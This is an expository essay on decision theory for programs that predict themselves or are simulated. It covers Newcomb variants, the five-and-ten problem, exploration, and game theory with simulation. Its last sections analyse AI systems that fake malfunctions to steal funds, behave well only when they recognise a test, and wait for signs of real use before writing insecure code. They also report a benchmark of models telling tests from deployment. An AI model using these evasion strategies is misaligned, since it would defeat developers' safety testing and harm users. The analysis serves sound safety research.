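A programmer can easily choose from this table. It is less clear how a program that is already running should compare policies, because it has only one text and will give only one output. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that people who study a decision problem from outside can insert different agents and see which does best, but an agent inside the problem cannot replace itself in this way.

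In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, the agent supposes that its decision procedure gives each possible output in turn, and compares the results. If the procedure actually outputs "both boxes", the supposition that it outputs "one box" is mathematically false. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. This involves no mathematical falsehood, because such agents are possible.

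A program could put Schwarz's suggestion into practice by running the predictor on the texts of other programs. Given the text "take one box", the predictor would fill the box. But the predictor actually forecasts the behavior of the longer program that makes these comparisons. The agent benefits only if the predictor can also prove that this longer program will take one box.

Versions of the problem have a similar difficulty when the agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and chooses the action with the best proven payoff. The LessWrong user orthonormal described two such versions in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. The agent takes one box in one version, but in the other it fails in the way Slepnev had described, as Slepnev pointed out in a comment.

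In the version that fails, the agent proves that taking one box would give it $0, but not that it would give $1,000,000. A commenter on the post notes that the agent's proof system does not prove that the predictor's system is consistent, which might justify taking both boxes. If the agent could prove that the predictor's proofs were reliable, a proof that it would take both boxes would make "I take one box" false. Any statement beginning "if I take one box" would then be true, including "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000." The commenter finds it worrying that the agent proves only the $0 statement, when it could have proved both or neither.

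Another difficulty is deciding when to choose the policy. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page, has the agent reason for a short time and then choose a policy for using the results of longer reasoning. If the agent chooses after 500 steps, a predictor with 1,000 steps can simulate that choice and learn the policy, but the agent doesn't have time to finish simulating the predictor first. If the agent chooses after 5,000 steps, it can learn the forecast before choosing, and the original problem returns. But 500 steps may be too few to find a good policy in a more complicated problem, and the agent needs to know roughly how powerful the predictor is to set the limit.

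An agent that can act before the forecast could avoid these difficulties by changing its own incentives. It could deposit $1,001 with someone who will return the money only if it takes one box. Taking both boxes would then gain $1,000 but forfeit the $1,001 deposit, so even a causal reasoner who knew the contents would do $1 better by taking one box. The predictor would foresee this and fill the box. However, the agent must know about the problem in advance and have a third party to hold the deposit.

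### Declining to run the predictor

The agent could also refuse to run the predictor. An evidential reasoner takes one box as long as it does not know the forecast, so the predictor fills the box if it can establish from the code that the agent will not look. By evidential reasoning, avoiding the forecast is therefore worth up to $999,000. Refusing does not help a causal reasoner, which takes both boxes whether or not it knows the contents.

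Some philosophers think that remaining ignorant should make no difference. Neal discusses a story by John Pollock in which the predictor bases its forecast on a gene, and the agent can take a test that shows which version of the gene it has. Pollock argues that the agent would take both boxes after either result, so it should take both without the test. Arif Ahmed replies that the problems are different because the agent's choice is evidence about the contents of the box before the test but not after it. Neal sides with Pollock.

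The case for staying ignorant is stronger in Slepnev's problem than in Pollock's, because a predictor that reads the agent's code can respond to an instruction in it not to look, while a gene stays the same whether or not the agent takes the test. But this doesn't answer Pollock's question of why an agent that has not looked should take one box when it knows it would take both after either result.

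"Not looking" is also hard to define for a real program. The programmer could forbid the agent to run the predictor's code, but the agent might still learn the forecast by running a different program that gives the same output, or by proving what the predictor will do. By Rice's theorem, no program can always decide whether another program's output matches the predictor's. The agent could test a program by running it for a limited number of steps, but if the program finished, the agent would have seen the forecast it was trying to avoid.

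## An agent that predicts its own choice while choosing

An agent with no predictor to run can still forecast its own choice from its habits, preferences or source code. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that it should not do so while it is still choosing. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. On their view, a diner deciding between red and white wine should not assign any probability to choosing the red. The waiter may assign one, and Levi would also let the diner assign one an hour before dinner.

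Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the thesis. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of its options. The strong thesis is that it assigns them no probabilities at all. Both concern only the agent's own view of its present choice. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that even someone with full information about a free agent cannot always predict what the agent will do, which is closer to Scriven's claim.

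### The argument from betting

The main arguments for the strong thesis rely on measuring probabilities by bets. Suppose someone would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains. Their betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and on this view that is also the probability they assign to rain.

Spohn argued in 1977 that bets on one's own acts do not work this way. Suppose the white wine is worth $4 more to the diner than the red. A bet on red that costs $10 and pays $15 would gain the diner $5, so the diner should buy it, drink the red and come out $1 ahead. A bet on red that costs $4 and pays $6 would gain only $2, so the diner should refuse it and drink the white. The price is 2/3 of the payout in both cases, so no betting rate explains why the diner accepts one and refuses the other. If probabilities are betting rates, the diner has no probability for choosing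 red.

Rabinowicz objects that this diner must be certain of drinking the red after buying the bet, which requires certainty about his own rationality. But a diner who had that certainty, and could work out which choice was rational, would assign his options probabilities of 0 and 1, which the weak thesis forbids. A revised argument needs only the premise that the diner will probably drink the red if he buys the bet. The offer of the bet then makes him more likely to drink the red, so his response to it cannot measure how likely he was to drink it before the offer.

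Rabinowicz accepts that the revised argument rules out betting rates for present options, but he denies that it rules out probabilities. Hájek also rejects the inference from no betting rates to no probabilities in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. The bet interferes with what it is supposed to measure, but he clearly has a degree of confidence without it. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce also argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

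Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could avoid the interference. The diner agrees to trade a bet on red at a fixed price without knowing whether he will have to buy or sell it, so the agreement gives him no extra reason to drink either wine. If he judges the agreement by its worst case, he accepts only when the price divided by the payout equals his probability for red. At any other price, either buying or selling would lose money on average. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely uncertain about which side of a bet they will have to take.

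### The argument from available options

Levi's argument starts from the purpose of principles of rational choice, which is to rule out some of an agent's options. Suppose the white wine is worth 10 to the diner and the red 6, and someone offers a bet that pays 5 if the diner chooses white. If the bet costs 5, the diner has four options, since they can choose either wine with or without the bet.

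| | Choose white | Choose red |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet | 10 | 1 |
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 6 |

Buying the bet and choosing white is as good as any other option, even though the price equals the payout, so the diner's betting rate for white is 1. If this is also his probability, he is certain to choose white, and by the weak thesis red is no longer an option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only the best options would ever be available and the principles would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this by denying that the diner has probabilities for his options.

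Rabinowicz rejects the inference from the combined option to the betting rate. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Similarly, the diner may be willing to buy the bet and choose white, but not to buy the bet if he has any doubt that he will then choose white. Levi replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that the diner controls the whole combination, which leaves no room for such doubt. If the diner considers the bet separately, as something that might or might not pay off, he is no longer deliberating about the wine.

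Hájek rejects several other steps. A rational agent need not be certain of its own rationality. Even if it is certain, it may need time to find out which option is best, and until then the inferior options remain possible as far as it knows. If Levi's agent sees the best option immediately, it never deliberates, so Hájek suggests the thesis should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". He adds that a person who is certain of choosing the red wine is still able to choose the white.

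A program that needs 1,000 steps to compare two options has not chosen either after 500 steps, even if its programmer has proved that it always chooses the better one.

### Do these probabilities have a use?

In his 2007 reply, Levi says that an agent cannot use probabilities for its own options to calculate expected values, which makes them useless for deliberation. He says he never claimed that having them was incoherent. Spohn had argued similarly that, when deliberating, an agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is.

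Rabinowicz answers that uselessness is no reason to discard a probability, since the evidence for it does not disappear when deliberation begins. He also suggests that an agent could use these probabilities to save effort, by giving less thought to unattractive options it is unlikely to choose. It could also use them to track how its inclinations change during deliberation, which matters when leaning towards one option is evidence that another would be better. Hájek points to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who models deliberation as the repeated revision of such probabilities. Joyce holds that causal decision theory does not require agents to predict their own acts, but that the ability to form beliefs about them while deliberating is essential to human agency.

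The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for some other events. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. His wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, so if he has no probability for going there, he can have none for her worrying. A weaker connection has the same effect. Suppose she would worry with probability 0.9 if he went to Iraq and 0.1 if he went to Italy. An overall probability of 0.3 that she will worry then implies a probability of (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25, that he will go to Iraq. Spohn and Levi accept that the thesis extends this far.

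Levi uses the thesis to challenge Newcomb's problem. If an agent knows only how likely each choice is given each forecast, it needs a probability for the forecast to work out what its choice indicates about the forecast. But that probability would also give it a probability for its choice. Levi concludes that this version is not a proper decision problem. His objection does not affect versions that state the predictor's accuracy separately for each choice, because the agent can then compare its options without asking how likely it is to take them.

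Liu and Price defend the thesis by appealing to "transparency". A person asked whether he believes it will rain usually considers the weather, not his own mind. In the same way, an agent asked what it will do can answer by considering what to do, and no separate question is left for it to answer by prediction. People often do answer this way, but the argument does not rule out that they could also consult the evidence of their past choices.

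### The five-and-ten problem

A program's forecast of its own choice can be a theorem about its source code. *Embedded Agency* uses the five-and-ten problem to show how such a theorem can lead to a bad decision. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is money.

If the agent compares its options by conditional probability and is certain that it will take the $5, it has to divide 0 by 0 to find the expected payoff of taking the $10. An agent that searches for proofs avoids this division. It knows its own code and the code of its environment, which simply pays out the bill that the agent takes, and it works as follows:

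1. Search for proofs, up to a fixed limit, of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is larger than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

It seems that no such proof could exist, because the $10 bill is worth more. But let P be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The agent can prove P by the following argument:

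1. Suppose P has a proof within the limit. Then the agent's search succeeds and it takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because its "if" part is false.
3. So if P has a proof within the limit, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the code.
4. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, P does have such a proof if the limit is large enough.

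The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More computing power makes the result worse, since an agent with a very short search finds nothing and takes the $10 by default. Checking the proof further does not help, because it contains no error. P is true of this agent, which never takes the $10 and so never observes the larger payoff.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the argument on the grounds that a proof can exist without a particular search finding it. This objection is correct for a search that skips some proofs, because the argument's first step then fails, but it does not apply to a search that covers every proof up to a large enough limit.

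*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". This rule treats a proof that one will do something as a reason to do it, a mistake people rarely make. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski considers someone who knows he will take the $10 and has absurd ideas about taking the $5, such as that he would have to be blind to do it. These ideas do no harm because he takes the $10 anyway. The program's equally absurd conclusions are about taking the $10, and they keep it from doing so.

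### Changing the order or length of the search

The agent above is biased, because it takes the $5 whenever it finds the right kind of proof and the $10 only by default. *Decision Theories* describes a less biased program that proves a payoff for each action and takes the better one. It receives $1 for output a and $10 for output b. It might prove these payoffs and output b. But it might first prove that it will output a, infer that b would give it $0, and output a. Both sequences are logically consistent, and the order of its proof search determines which one occurs.

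The program cannot ignore every statement about its own output. *Decision Theories* notes that such a statement can appear in coded form, and no program can recognise every code. The program may also learn about its own choice from a copy. In an example by Garrabrant, two identical programs each face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each ignores proofs about its own choice but can still prove that its twin will take the $5, which implies that it would get nothing by taking the $10. If the programs default to $5 when their proofs conflict, they can prove this about each other by Löb's theorem.

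Another repair is to check short proofs first. This works in the simple problem, where a few lines of reasoning about the environment's code establish the correct payoffs. But *Embedded Agency* warns that spurious proofs, like the proof of P, can also be short. Suppose the code that pays out the $10 is so complicated that the shortest proof of its result has a billion characters. A spurious proof does not need to analyse that code, since it only has to show that the agent will not take the $10. A length limit strict enough to exclude the spurious proof would also exclude the correct one, and the result would then depend on the default.

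An adversary can also exploit the search. *Decision Theories* reports a proof by Vladimir Slepnev that a search can return only valid proofs and still mislead the agent. The search continues until it finds one chosen spurious proof. If that proof exists, the agent acts on it and makes its conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Another LessWrong user, gRR, showed that malicious code in the game can mislead an agent whose search is sound. Garrabrant had suggested informally that proof length might show which consequences of an untaken action are genuine, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs a case in which this test fails.

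### Taking an action after proving one will not

Before comparing payoffs, an agent with the "chicken rule" checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it immediately takes that action. Suppose such an agent proved "if I take $10, I get $0". It can also prove from the environment's code that taking the $10 gives it $10, so it can prove that it will not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and its proof system would have proved something false. If the system proves only true statements, the proof that taking the $10 yields $0 cannot exist, and the agent can use the correct payoffs.

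An agent with this rule is a diagonal program that contradicts only its own proofs. An observer who trusts the agent's proof system can still work out that it will take the $10. Because the agent can't prove that it won't take a given option, the rule gives it something close to what Levi requires of a person.

Garrabrant points out that the rule relies on the agent drawing every consequence of what it proves. A limited search might find a proof of "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without separately proving "I take $5". The rule would not apply, but the agent could still use the longer statement to complete the argument from Löb's theorem. The rule is also dangerous if the proof system is unreliable. If an agent mistakenly proved that it would not destroy its own equipment, the rule would make it do so.

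### Trying every action at random

An agent can avoid dividing by zero by remaining slightly uncertain about what it will do, for example by assigning a probability of 1 percent to taking the $10. But Garrabrant argues that this uncertainty is unjustified if the agent never takes the $10. The uncertainty also doesn't correct the agent's mistaken expectation that it would get nothing from taking the $10.

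In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant demonstrates this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. Suppose one wealthy trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and very little if it takes the $10. The agent believes the market and takes the $5. The first bet is correct, and the market cancels the second because the agent did not take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can repeat both bets every round.

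With real exploration, the agent takes each action with a small probability ε, whatever payoff it expects. Whenever the agent tries the $10, the trader loses money on its wrong prediction, so the market eventually predicts the correct payoff. The agent then passes up the $10 in at most about a fraction ε of rounds.

Exploration also makes the agent try actions it should never take. If one available action would permanently shut it down and ε is 0.01, its chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. Reducing ε to 0.0001 raises that chance to about 90 percent, but the agent then tries the $10 bill only about once in 10,000 rounds until it learns that the bill is worth more. Garrabrant considers an agent that instead simulates what would have happened if its random numbers had been different, and so learns from mistakes it almost never makes. This works only if the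 environment does not also respond to what the agent does in those simulations.

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from random trials, because taking an action by chance differs from being the kind of agent that chooses it. Garrabrant gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent receives a large reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows as much as the agent but cannot foresee when the agent will explore. Suppose the reward is $100 times the predicted probability of taking the $5, and the agent takes its less preferred option 1 percent of the time.

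| The agent usually takes | Payoff from $5 | Payoff from $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | $6 | $11 |

In both rows, the $10 bill pays $5 more, so the agent learns to take it and ends up with about $11 per round instead of $104. Its random trials compare the effects of the actions while the prediction stays the same, as causal decision theory does. Similarly, an exploring agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to defect against an opponent that tries to imitate it, because the opponent cannot anticipate the random defections.

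### Predicting from outside and deciding from within

Predicting one's own act relies on evidence about what will happen, whereas deciding to act relies on reasons for doing so. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines a volunteer with a brain implant through which neuroscientists can control his thoughts and behaviour. They tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them. He can then predict that he will go for a walk, even though he hasn't decided to.

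In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova formulates the thesis as a restriction on using evidence about one's likely choice while deliberating. Under this version, a diner can be 70 percent confident of ordering the red, and tell a friend so, as long as the diner doesn't use that confidence to choose the wine. The five-and-ten problem supports a restriction of this kind. An observer can safely prove which bill the agent will take, but the agent goes wrong when it uses the same fact as a premise to conclude that the other bill is worthless.

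Banning all such premises would go too far. Someone deciding whether to agree to write a book review may need to predict whether she will finish it on time. Levi allows this, because writing the review is a later choice. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a general ban, but argues that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still matters somewhat to someone who expects to fall short. So the reviewer's prediction may give her a reason to decline, but it does not justify agreeing to write the review and then neglecting it.

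Even Rabinowicz's suggestion that agents should spend less time on improbable options carries some of the same risk. An option may be improbable only because the agent has never examined it. Ignoring it then keeps its probability low, and the agent may never discover that it was the best choice. Ignoring an improbable option does save effort when the agent has already found good reasons against it.

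## A player who pays to simulate another

The programs in the earlier games could run each other for free, though doing so took computing time. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, at a fixed cost c. A simulator that pays learns what the other player will do and then chooses its best response. The simulated player either doesn't find out that it has been simulated or can't react to it.

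If the simulated player randomises, the simulation reveals the move it actually makes, not just the probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the simulator would win every round, even against an opponent that chose each move with probability 1/3. The simulator is like a predictor that has a program's actual random bits.

### A trust game

Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split equally. But Bobble can instruct the AI to defect by faking a malfunction and taking all $150,000. The table lists Alice's payoff first, in thousands of dollars.

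| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then chooses | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice can choose only the first two rows. If there is any chance that she will trust the AI, Bobble does better by defecting, since it gets 150 instead of 25 when she trusts it. But if Bobble always defects, Alice should walk out. So in every equilibrium she walks out and both get 0. In these equilibria Bobble defects at least 20 percent of the time, since otherwise Alice would gain by trusting it.

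Suppose that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI. If she always did, Bobble would always cooperate, because Alice would catch every defection. But she could then save $7,000 by trusting the AI without simulating it. If she never simulated, the game would be the same as before and she would walk out. Cooperation is therefore possible in equilibrium only if she sometimes simulates the AI and sometimes trusts it without simulating.

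A player that randomises in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from each action it uses, since otherwise it would drop the worse one. This determines both players' probabilities:

1. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly. Cooperating always gives Bobble 25, while defecting gives it 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates. These are equal on average when 150t = 25, so t = 1/6.
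2. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Compared with blind trust, simulating saves Alice 100 when Bobble defects, but always costs her 7. The two options are equally good when 100d = 7, so d = 0.07.

Alice therefore simulates with probability 5/6, and Bobble defects 7 percent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Bobble steals her money only when it defects and she trusts it without simulating, which happens about 1.2 percent of the time.

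The option to simulate doesn't guarantee this outcome, because the game has an equilibrium without simulation as well as the cooperative one. If Alice expects Bobble to cooperate at most 28 percent of the time, simulating gains her at most 0.28 × 25 = 7 before the cost, so it isn't worth paying for. She walks out, and Bobble has no reason to change its behaviour.

### What happens as the cost grows

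Alice simulates with probability 5/6 at every cost c between 0 and 20, because her probability of simulating has to keep Bobble indifferent and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on c. Bobble defects with probability c/100.

| Cost c | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average payoff | Bobble's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 of the time | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
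| 15 | 5/6 of the time | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | Never | At least 20% | 0 | 0 |

Each additional $1,000 of cost lowers Alice's average payoff by $1,250. At a cost of 20, she does no better than if she walked out, and above 20 the cooperative equilibrium disappears. If someone paid her to simulate, so that c was negative, she would always simulate and Bobble would always cooperate.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that other two-player games follow the same pattern. An equilibrium can change abruptly only at finitely many simulation costs, called breakpoints. Between breakpoints, the simulator's probabilities can stay the same while the simulated player's change linearly with c. They also prove that if the simulator simulates only some of the time, what it learns is worth exactly c on average. So Alice does no better when she simulates than when she trusts blindly, but she benefits because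 the possibility of simulation makes Bobble cooperate more often.

### When simulation helps both players

The trust game is an example of what Kovařík and colleagues call a generalised trust game. In such a game, if the simulated player could publicly commit to one action before the simulator moved, every resulting equilibrium would be better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. If Bobble could commit to cooperating, for example, each player would get 25 instead of 0, so the only obstacle to this outcome is that Alice can't trust Bobble.

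In such games, if c is low enough, there is an equilibrium with simulation in which both players do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. The theorem also requires that if several responses to an action are equally good for the simulator, they are equally good for the simulated player.

Another theorem is about how hard it is to find equilibria in games with "generic" payoffs, meaning that the theorem holds with probability 1 if we draw every payoff independently at random between 0 and 1. If c is positive but below the first breakpoint, each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium, and a program can find all the equilibria in a number of steps proportional to the size of the payoff table. Without simulation, no known method finds even one equilibrium of every two-player game in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the table's size.

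The condition on payoffs excludes many ordinary games. Even the trust game isn't generic, since walking out gives both players 0 whatever Bobble does. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every original one. This means the problem is at least as hard as any in co-NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check evidence for a "no" answer.

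### When simulation makes players worse off

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 10. The simulator wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. Without simulation, it loses 0.8 per round on average, but with free simulation it wins every round.

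Free and voluntary simulation can also hurt the simulator. In the game below, the simulator chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always prefers left, so the simulator chooses down and gets 2. If the simulator is going to simulate, the other player can choose right, because the simulator's best response to right is up. The other player then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1. When simulation is free, this outcome is also an equilibrium.

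Simulation can hurt both players if they need privacy to cooperate. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, a founder invites a partner to join a startup that will earn each of them 100. The partner keeps the profits in an account with a four-letter password, which the founder can try to guess. A correct guess gives the founder 200 and the partner −10. A wrong guess sends the founder to jail, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so if the partner picks one at random, the founder won't guess and both get 100.

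But simulation reveals the password even if the partner chooses it at random. If simulating costs little, the founder will be tempted to steal the money, so the partner has reason to stay out. Suppose that staying out is worth 0 to both and that simulating costs 7. The method we used for the trust game gives an equilibrium in which the founder simulates with probability 10/11 and the partner joins 7 percent of the time. The founder averages 7 and the partner 0. Both would be better off if the founder couldn't simulate. In other games, the players gain from simulation only if its cost is above zero but not too high.

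### When simulation reveals only the probabilities

A simulator often can't predict the other player's random numbers. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies simulations that reveal only the probabilities of a program's actions. In the password example, the founder would learn only that the partner picks a password at random, so the partner could safely join.

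However, this kind of simulation doesn't help Alice. If Bobble submitted an AI that always cooperated, it could do better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because a simulation would still lead Alice to trust it. Bobble can lower the rate to 80 percent, where trusting the AI gives Alice exactly 0 on average and Bobble 50. But then Alice can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate and walks out as before.

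The same failure occurs in every game where the simulated player sees the simulator's action before choosing its own, as long as that player never picks a response when another would be better for both. The trust game fits this description because the AI's choice matters only after Alice has trusted it.

Simulation can still help if Alice has a safer way to cooperate. In a slightly different game, full trust gives each player 20 if the AI cooperates, and −100 to Alice and 100 to Bobble if it defects. Partial trust gives each player 10 if the AI cooperates, and −25 to Alice and 25 to Bobble if it defects. The AI can't tell how much Alice trusts it. If it cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, a simulation leads Alice to choose partial trust instead of full trust, which is worse for Bobble. Bobble therefore has a reason not to go below 88 percent, where full trust still gives Alice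 about 5.9 on average. If simulating reduces Alice's payoff by 2, then in one equilibrium Bobble submits the 88 percent AI 92 percent of the time and an AI that always defects the rest of the time. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating, and she gains about 3.4 on average.

### If the simulated player recognises the simulation

All of these results assume that a program can't behave differently when it is simulated. Suppose Bobble's AI recognises every simulation, cooperates in it, and defects when it has Alice's real savings. The simulation always shows cooperation, so Alice learns nothing from it, and in equilibrium she walks out.

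This problem arises even if the AI recognises simulations only occasionally. Suppose it recognises a simulation with probability r and cooperates only when it recognises one. If Alice always simulates and trusts the AI whenever it cooperates, defecting gives Bobble 150r on average, while honest cooperation gives it 25. Defecting is better if r is above 1/6, so simulating every time would no longer deter Bobble. Bobble could also show Alice the code of a different AI, or change the code afterwards.

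*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a way to keep players uncertain about whether they are simulated. It begins with a simpler arrangement that fails. Before two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, a device shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. The simulated programs have no such device, so a program that has watched a simulation knows that it is real and that nobody will respond to its move. Each real program does better by defecting, whatever the simulation showed, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

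### Simulations that contain further simulations

In recursive joint simulation, the simulated players have the device too. It works as follows:

1. With a small probability, say 1 percent, the device refuses to run a simulation, and the players choose their moves without seeing anything.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the whole situation, including the players and the device, which may run further simulations in the same way.
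3. It then shows the players the moves from all of these simulations, and they choose their own.

Only the real players' moves determine the payoffs. The random refusals end the chain with probability 1, as with the epsilon-grounded FairBot. But here both players watch the same simulations instead of running their own. Programs with a shared random sequence similarly respond to the same simulated rounds.

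A player that has seen five simulations could be the real player or could be inside a simulation that a higher player will see. With a 1 percent refusal rate, it has a 1 percent chance of being real, however many simulations it has seen. If the device runs each further simulation with probability p, the player has exactly n levels above it with probability pⁿ(1 − p). Thirders accept these probabilities, and so do some halfers, because only one pair of players in the chain sees any given number of simulations, so no player faces the same decision twice. Other halfers reject them because they give more weight to possibilities in which a player makes fewer decisions.

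This uncertainty makes cooperation possible. Suppose both players use grim trigger, so each cooperates unless it has seen a defection. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used above, a player that defects gains 1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the players above it see the defection and defect too, so its real counterpart gets 1 instead of 3. With p = 0.99, the expected gain is 0.01 and the expected loss is 1.98. Cooperation is an equilibrium as long as p is at least 1/3, so the device can refuse up to 2/3 of the time, the same limit as for FairBot's ε. This requires a simulated player to care about what happens to the real one, as the simulated copy must in Newcomb's problem.

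### Why this is equivalent to a repeated game

The players in the innermost simulation move first. The players one level up see one earlier round, and so on up to the real players, who move last. The chain therefore looks like a repeated game in which only the last round counts.

In an ordinary repeated game, the payoffs from every round count. If the game continues after each round with probability p, it reaches round t + 1 with probability pᵗ. If we multiply all payoffs by 1 − p, to put both games on the same scale, that round has a weight of pᵗ(1 − p) in the expected total. In recursive joint simulation, pᵗ(1 − p) is the probability that the real move comes after exactly t simulated rounds. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, so the games have the same equilibria.

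This equivalence holds for any finite game and any number of players, so the folk theorem for repeated games also applies. If p is high enough, an equilibrium can give the players any combination of payoffs that is possible in the original game and gives each player more than its threat point. Some of these equilibria are unfair. For example, one player could insist that whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, it defects while the other cooperates. Kovařík and colleagues expect players to agree to use such a device only if they all expect to gain from it.

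A known limit on the number of simulations changes the result. Suppose the device simulates with probability 0.8 each time but can run at most three simulations. The four possible rounds have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. A player that has seen three simulations knows that it is real, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player that has seen two knows that any player above it will defect, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to players that have seen one or none. Some other games still allow cooperation when the number of rounds is fixed.

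How easily the players could recognise a simulation depends on what information they receive. Suppose two donors each write a program that takes a list of the amounts the programs gave in earlier simulations and outputs a donation of up to $100,000. A trusted third party runs the programs and makes the donations. The programs receive only this list, so they can't tell a simulated run from the real one. But if the programs had to make the donations themselves from the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems to hide which runs were simulated.

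### Tests of AI systems

A safety test is also a simulation of this kind, because developers observe an AI system in an artificial situation to predict what it will do in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it writes no insecure code in the tests. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to write insecure code once released.

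What a perfect result shows depends on how a misaligned assistant behaves:

- If it defects at a fixed rate of 1 percent, it will almost certainly fail. After a pass, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are about 1 to 23,000.
- If it recognises every test, it can behave well in all of them and defect after release. A pass leaves the probability of misalignment at 50 percent.
- If it can't distinguish tests from real use, and gains nothing from being released unless it defects, its best strategy is to defect about once in 1,001 tasks. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing and defects about 10 times after release. A pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 27 percent.

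More tests can be useless if an assistant can recognize even some real tasks. Suppose 1 percent of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, and no test does. A misaligned assistant does best by waiting for that sign. It passes every test, even if there are a million, and then defects in about 100 of the 10,000 uses. If instead only tests contain signs, which identify them as tests, the assistant has reason to defect when it sees none, so a test without a sign can still catch it.

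*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The models classified 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

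These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. But the paper also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

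A pass still shows that a model can do the task safely. It is evidence that the model will do so in real use only to the extent that the model can't tell a test from real use, or wouldn't behave differently if it could. Since the tested models often can tell, developers need separate evidence about whether they behave differently.

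## Self-prediction with randomised or probabilistic answers

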